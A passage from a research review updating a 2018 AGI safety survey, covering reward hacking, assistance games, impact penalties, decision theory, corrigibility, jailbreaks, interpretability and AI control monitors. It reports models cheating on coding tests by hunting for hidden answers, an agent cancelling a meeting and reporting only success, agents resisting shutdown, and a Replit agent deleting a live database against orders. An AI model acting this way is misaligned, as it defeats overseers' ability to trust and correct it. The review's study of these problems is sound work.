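Debate can help human judges as well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 participants. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still modest given that guessing would get 50%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side. The results for AI judges were inconsistent.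 GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Debate helped in three of their five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. With only five pairings, the explanation is still a hypothesis. Research on debate has plainly grown since 2018, but none of these experiments shows that a developer relies on it to train a released model.

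### Gaming the reward and corrupting it

The standard example of reward gaming is an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race, but scored about 20% more than it would have by winning. The reward function worked exactly as written. An example of reward corruption would be a household robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

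Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used both examples in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* and analysed them as one mathematical problem, in which the reward an agent observes differs from the reward its designers intended. They proved that the problem has no general solution. The shower's reward may be false and the reward for baking cakes genuine, or the other way round. The robot observes the same rewards in both cases, so it can't tell which case it is in without further information.

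Cross-checking can supply that information. An ordinary RL agent learns only the reward of the situation it is in, so it has no other reading to check the shower's reward against. But a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is really so valuable. If at most two situations give false readings, readings of the shower's value from five different situations are enough, because at least three must be right. An agent that can compare sources has much less reason to seek out a corrupt one. The proof assumes that the errors come from faulty perception in particular places, so it does not cover cases where every source makes the same mistake, for example because people are wrong about what they want.

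Researchers now usually call both problems reward hacking, and language models do both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists cases in which models looked up stored answers, which is closer to gaming, and cases in which they manipulated the timer that measured their performance, which is closer to corruption. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models took such shortcuts in tool-use tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, GPT-4o did in 0.9% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in 13.9%. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which took shortcuts in only 0.6% of cases. This suggests that the extra training encouraged cheating, but the comparison covers just two models.

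A model that scores zero for cheating on one test may still cheat on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested models on difficult programming problems, leaving out OpenAI's, and found that nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, recovered discarded data from the version-control system, and looked through the rest of the computer for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and kept trying even though the researchers had closed the usual leaks. The survey was right to give reward hacking so much attention. Its examples in 2018 came from games and thought experiments, but the problem now affects tools that programmers use at work.

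### Did cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fade?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats assistance as a game in which a person and an agent share a reward that only the person knows. The agent has to infer the reward from the person's actions. Knowing this, the person may choose actions that are inefficient but informative, as a teacher does, and the agent can interpret them as hints. The agent also has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Everitt, Lea and Hutter considered CIRL safer than standard RL, though Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had constructed a case in which an agent misperceives the person's actions in one situation and wrongly concludes that the person wants to stay there.

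Researchers now usually call these games assistance games. For years they could solve them only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals, because planning while uncertain about the goal takes an enormous amount of computation and the agent also needs an accurate model of how people behave. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues made a large advance with an agent that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. A standard RL algorithm learned to do almost nothing on this task, since most of its guesses about where to put a block were wrong and lowered its reward. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. Part of its neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose the agent's next action.

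The trained assistant built about a quarter of the house and saved a simulated person around 65 actions. It also learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues found RLHF hard to apply to Minecraft and tested only the imitation stage that comes before it, so the comparison doesn't show that assistance games are better than RLHF. They sketched how to train a language model with assistance games but haven't done it.

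Theorists still study CIRL. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) looks for algorithms that provably learn to play such games as well as possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves a special class in which a single step resolves the robot's uncertainty, because full planning is still too slow to run while a robot is working. But CIRL has had little influence on how developers train their products. The method that spread instead came from Christiano and colleagues, who pointed out in 2017 that it was a special case of CIRL in which the person can only state preferences.

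### Optimising less, and changing less

The survey reported two proposals for limiting the damage when a reward function is wrong. Jessica Taylor of MIRI suggested one of them, quantilization, which makes an agent optimise less. The agent takes a set of actions that people trust, such as those a competent employee might take, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the best fraction q. No action is more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from the whole set, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as high. If one action in 10,000 is disastrous and q is 0.1, the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. An agent that maximised reward would choose it every time if it scored highest.

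A smaller q brings more reward but weakens the guarantee, which also weakens when an agent chooses repeatedly. After three choices in a row with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could be up to 1,000 times as likely as before. Somebody also has to supply the trusted set, which is difficult for tasks that no person has ever done.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect this kind of restraint to be worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at everything it does. Quantilization has faded as a practical method, though it still appeals to theorists. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that disasters remain possible in simple models even when developers can enforce strong guarantees, and mentions quantilizers as one possible way forward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect reward can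 be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

An impact penalty leaves the agent free to optimise but charges it for changing the world. The survey called the measurement of impact "a major open question". The best-known answer came later, from Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their method, attainable utility preservation, designers choose several extra goals and calculate how well the agent could achieve each one after taking an action, compared with doing nothing. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set it out, the agent maximises

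R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / scale

Here R is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, a₀ is doing nothing, and Q_i is how well the agent could still do on extra goal i. The scale makes the penalty comparable across situations, and λ sets its weight. An agent that breaks a machine is penalized because it can no longer achieve any goal that needs the machine. It is also penalized for gaining new powers.

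Overman and Bayati identify three weaknesses: the Q values are hard to compute, designers have no guidance on which λ is safe, and the method gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. A more basic difficulty is that every useful action changes something, and a penalty can separate good changes from bad ones only if it reflects what people care about, which is what the designers couldn't specify. Overman and Bayati replace the Q values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. They raise λ after each harmful outcome and lower it after safe ones. This makes the idea usable with language models, but the designers still have to decide what counts as harm.

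For language-model agents, researchers have mostly turned from penalising side effects to testing for them, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tasks that needed something already in use, such as memory or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task but made an existing task fail. One model, asked to book a room for a client meeting, cancelled a team's regular meeting and reported only that the booking had succeeded. Instructions to leave existing tasks alone reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Every case was designed to contain a conflict, and the agents had system privileges that let them interfere, though nobody had authorised them to. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that side effects are still a problem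 now that researchers have mostly moved on from the 2018 methods for dealing with them.

### Moral theories, brains and constitutions

Everitt, Lea and Hutter pointed out that even if a system learns values from data, the data and the learning algorithm could still influence which moral theory it ends up with. They described proposals based on evolutionary psychology and on Stoic virtues, and Kyle Bogosian's suggestion that an AGI should remain uncertain about which theory is correct, since it would then tend to avoid anything that one of them considers terrible. They also reported Daniel Eth's view that the safest route to AGI was probably to emulate a human brain, ideally that of an unusually moral person. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already objected that an emulated person would have new abilities and live in a very different environment, and so might not stay moral.

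Leading developers train language models and describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose, instead of taking either route. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements replace part of the human feedback in training. Such documents can contain exceptions and conflicting considerations that would be very hard to express as a reward function. But developers still have to decide whose values to include, and the model being trained learns from a judge's interpretation of the text, which it can exploit like any other reward.

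## Reliability, corrigibility, security, intelligibility and safe learning since 2018

Designers who gave an AGI the right goal would still have to make sure it kept that goal. An agent that can rewrite its own code could change its goal, on purpose or by accident. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such an agent would keep its goal unchanged.

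Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, rewards it for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace this function with one that always returns the top score. Its response depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. It makes the change, because every position will then look perfect.
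- An "ignorant" agent assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now. The change seems to make no difference, so it may make it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent predicts how the change would affect its later play, and judges that play by its present goal. It leaves the function alone, because otherwise it would stop trying to win.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter listed three conditions for an agent to keep its goal. It must use a model of the world to predict possible futures and judge them by its current goal. It must foresee how changing itself would affect its later behaviour. And its reward function must not favour self-modification, which is an assumption in the 2016 paper. Common RL methods break these conditions. Model-free agents, which learn which actions bring reward without modelling the world, break the first. Q-learning breaks the second because the agent learns as if it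 will always act optimally later. A learned reward function may break the third.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins. A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. It will resist designers who try to correct it, and if they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it will prefer to stop learning.

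### Functional decision theory and its critics

The survey's other topic under reliability was how an agent should decide when others can predict or copy it. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both.

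Causal decision theory (CDT) compares what each action would cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes or left one empty, so taking both always brings an extra $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the action that would be the best news. Taking one box brings $990,000 on average and taking both brings $11,000, so EDT recommends one box. But EDT goes wrong in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, although refusing doesn't protect it from cancer.

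Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a theory (FDT) under which an agent takes one box and smokes. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and asks which output would lead to the best results wherever that function is computed. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect computing the same function, just as two calculators given the same sum reach the same answer. If the function's output were "take both", the predictor would have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty. The lesion does not compute the function, so the agent ignores the correlation between smoking and cancer.

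Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote that FDT appears to avoid all known weaknesses of CDT and EDT. Philosophers soon pointed out weaknesses in FDT too. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), published the objections he had made as a referee for a journal that rejected Yudkowsky and Soares' paper. Suppose that a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone anyone they expect to refuse. Schwarz found this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and refusing can't undo that. He thought an engineer could get most of FDT's benefits by building a CDT agent that cares about others or is too proud to give in to threats.

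His technical objection is harder to answer. An FDT agent has to imagine that a function gives an output it does not give. Such an output is mathematically impossible, like 2 + 2 making 5, and in ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves left open how to reason about such cases.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) added a case called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to choose Right. FDT recommends Left, on the grounds that if you were someone who chose Left, there would almost certainly be no bomb.

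MacAskill also doubted that there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether it computes the same sums depends on what people there take the sign to mean. A predictor might rely only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, without computing the agent's function. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, the answer it was meant to avoid.

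Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the predictor acted. Someone with a policy of choosing Left saves $100 nearly every time and burns to death once in a trillion trillion times. This is a reasonable defence of FDT's advice in Bomb for anyone who accepts that standard, but MacAskill didn't accept it. Demski said that FDT's vagueness was partly deliberate, and that defining what a physical system computes is a problem for other theories too.

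FDT did reach a leading philosophy journal in 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's defense of it, *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The dispute has continued. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that adopting FDT would hardly benefit anyone if a government tortured everyone who believed in it. A commenter on LessWrong answered that one can invent such a punishment for any theory, and that FDT wins on "fair" problems. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if, roughly, its outcome depends on what an agent does and not on how it decides.

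*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse. It suggests treating FDT as a theory of the commitments one would have wanted to make in advance, and leaving the question of which act is rational to CDT or EDT. A month later, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defended CDT on Newcomb's problem. The survey's praise for FDT was premature, because the theory still lacks an agreed account of its central step.

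### What became of agent foundations

MIRI, where most of this work began, has largely moved into politics. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to align AI in time, but ChatGPT had made governments more willing to discuss the danger. It therefore wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski reported that MIRI had closed its agent foundations team as part of this change.

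In 2025 MIRI focused on promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a news channel and mentioned six new papers from its technical governance team. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance.

A few researchers elsewhere continue the mathematics. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, compiled by Arb Research, has about 800 links, of which 20 are to this work: ten on agent foundations, four on agents that modify themselves without losing their goals, and six on a related theory of learning. The counts are rough, since the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and a reader found invented titles in another part of the list. One group doing this work, Dovetail, led by Alex Altair, averaged two full-time staff in 2024, according to a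 comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*.

Some recent papers try to keep FDT's attractive results without its impossible suppositions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that plan for the worst of a set of possible worlds. The agents found the best policy for Newcomb's problem however accurate the predictor was, although the researchers had told them the payoffs. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes another theory, with the caveat that not everyone is likely to accept it.

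Researchers also still study AIXI, although they no longer expect reinforcement learning alone to produce AGI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to agents with goals other than reward, partly because developers now train their leading models mainly to predict text. The old puzzles now have a practical use in studying language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses Newcomb-like questions as one measure of how similar two models are, and finds that telling models about their similarity can lead them to cooperate. Agent foundations has nevertheless faded as a programme for making AGI safe, and there is little sign that any of this work affects how developers build their systems.

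### Three ways to make an agent accept correction

An agent that protects its goal will normally resist shutdown as well. Everitt, Lea and Hutter described three designs intended to prevent this.

The first is indifference. Suppose an agent expects 50 points if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off. If its designers award it 50 points on shutdown, it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown. The two amounts have to match, because with 60 points for shutdown the agent would try to get itself switched off. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the switch in working order.

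The second is ignorance, in which the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the switch, and so takes no precautions against it. Stuart Armstrong showed that this is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. It has a similar drawback, because the agent may break the switch by accident.

Uncertainty, the third design, gives the agent a reason to want correction. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, a robot can act at once or propose the action to a person who can switch it off. Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

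0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

A person with perfect judgment would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the person can tell whether the action is good and the robot can't.

People make mistakes, however. If the judge errs with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

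This falls below 4 once e exceeds 1/3, and the robot then stops deferring.

Smitha Milli and colleagues regarded that as sensible, because a robot that always obeys a fallible person will do worse than one that works out what the person wants. A good self-driving car, for example, should ignore a toddler who tells it to stop on a motorway. Since a robot might misjudge people's values, they suggested that it begin by obeying. Ryan Carey objected that people need an off switch most when designers have made a mistake, and that the same mistake may corrupt the robot's calculation.

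In the example, suppose the designers accidentally make the robot 95% sure that the action is good, when the true probability is still 80%. The robot now stops deferring once the judge's error rate, e, exceeds about 0.1. If the judge errs 20% of the time, the robot calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4, so it acts. The true values are 4 for acting and 5.6 for deferring. Milli and colleagues are right about a robot whose beliefs are sound, but Carey's objection matters more for safety, because a shutdown command is meant to work when nobody can be sure the robot's beliefs are sound.

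Developers now address corrigibility mainly in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that people can't yet verify whether a model's values and judgement deserve trust. It wants this priority to hold even if Claude's other values seem to conflict with it, a position closer to Carey's than to Milli's. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise bars models from adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own.

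Such rules are useful only if training makes models follow them, so researchers test whether models accept shutdown. Some models have resisted it in some tests. Theoretical work continues on a small scale. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists nine outputs under "other corrigibility".

### From altered images to manipulated language models

Everitt, Lea and Hutter's main example of a security problem came from image recognition. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a neural network misclassify it badly. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) reported that these changes partly exploited real but fragile statistical patterns, and that making a network robust to one kind of attack didn't protect it against others.

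Everitt, Lea and Hutter hoped for more from mathematical proof. They called Reluplex, a program by Guy Katz and colleagues, a breakthrough because it could verify how networks with 300 units would behave. Each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. If you know which units are passing on their input, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 units allow 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids trying them all by considering a unit's two cases separately only when necessary.

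Attackers can manipulate a language model with ordinary words. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) describes the usual defence, which is to add classifiers, monitors and procedures for responding quickly to new attacks around the model. These are meant to prevent harm even if the model remains vulnerable.

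These defences don't help when an attacker can download the model. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Stephen Casper of MIT reported finding about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had trained to lack safeguards. Carefully selecting the original training data makes such tampering about ten times harder, but current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile training.

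Researchers now often apply formal verification to what an AI system produces rather than to its network. For example, the system might write a program together with a proof that the program meets a precise specification. Max Tegmark presented an approach of this kind, "vericoding", at the same workshop. A proof can rule out a specified fault in software, but it can't show that a chatbot will never give dangerous advice, because nobody has a formal definition of dangerous advice. Developers still use a form of boxing when they run agents in sandboxes that restrict what the agents can reach, though these sandboxes are not always secure.

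### Looking inside the network

The survey's single paragraph on intelligibility mentions work by Chris Olah and colleagues on feature visualisation. Their method starts with random noise and adjusts it until a chosen unit in an image-recognition network responds as strongly as possible. The resulting picture suggests what the unit detects. Olah and others later traced how units work together. One example they found was a car detector that responded to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. But many units responded to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

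Language models have the same problem. One response is sparse coding, in which researchers train a second network to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally each feature has one meaning. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

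Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to trace a model's reasoning. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that it took the intermediate step of identifying the state. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

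Interpretability research has grown a great deal. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 44 outputs on sparse coding and 33 on reverse-engineering networks. It lists only three under a newer approach, pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes this approach as using simple tools on specific safety problems without trying to explain the whole network.

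According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the case for this approach is that such tools can quickly help with practical problems such as detecting hidden goals. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a particular concept in a model's internal activity. Another is the steering vector, a pattern that they add to this activity to change the model's behaviour, much as strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. Neither requires a complete account of the model's mechanisms, which is difficult to produce.

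### Learning without fatal mistakes

RL agents learn from their mistakes, which is dangerous if some mistakes are irreversible. Everitt, Lea and Hutter noted that a standard agent makes around a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff in a game. In 2017 William Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes with a catastrophe detector. At first a person watches the agent and blocks each disastrous action before it takes effect. A second network learns from these decisions and then takes over. This method prevented every catastrophe in simple games and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

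The detector depends on someone who can recognise a disaster before it happens. Zachary Lipton and colleagues removed that requirement by training a detector on the agent's own catastrophes, but some catastrophes must then happen first. The alternative, as *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* pointed out, is a formal definition of a mistake, which is rarely available outside games.

The problem became less pressing when developers began to train models mainly on text. A model that predicts the wrong next word gets a worse score, and nothing happens outside the computer. Later training by trial and error can also be fairly safe if the model is only solving mathematics problems or writing code in an isolated environment.

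Agents that act on real systems have brought the problem back. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. Such an agent can do damage long after training, whenever it meets a situation its training didn't cover. The side effects that Xie and colleagues measured in ClashBench were failures of this sort.

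The idea of a catastrophe detector has also returned, in monitors that check an agent's proposed actions and can block them. These monitors feature in research on AI control, an area for which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 22 outputs. Unlike Saunders and colleagues, control researchers assume that the agent may be trying to get a harmful action past the monitor.
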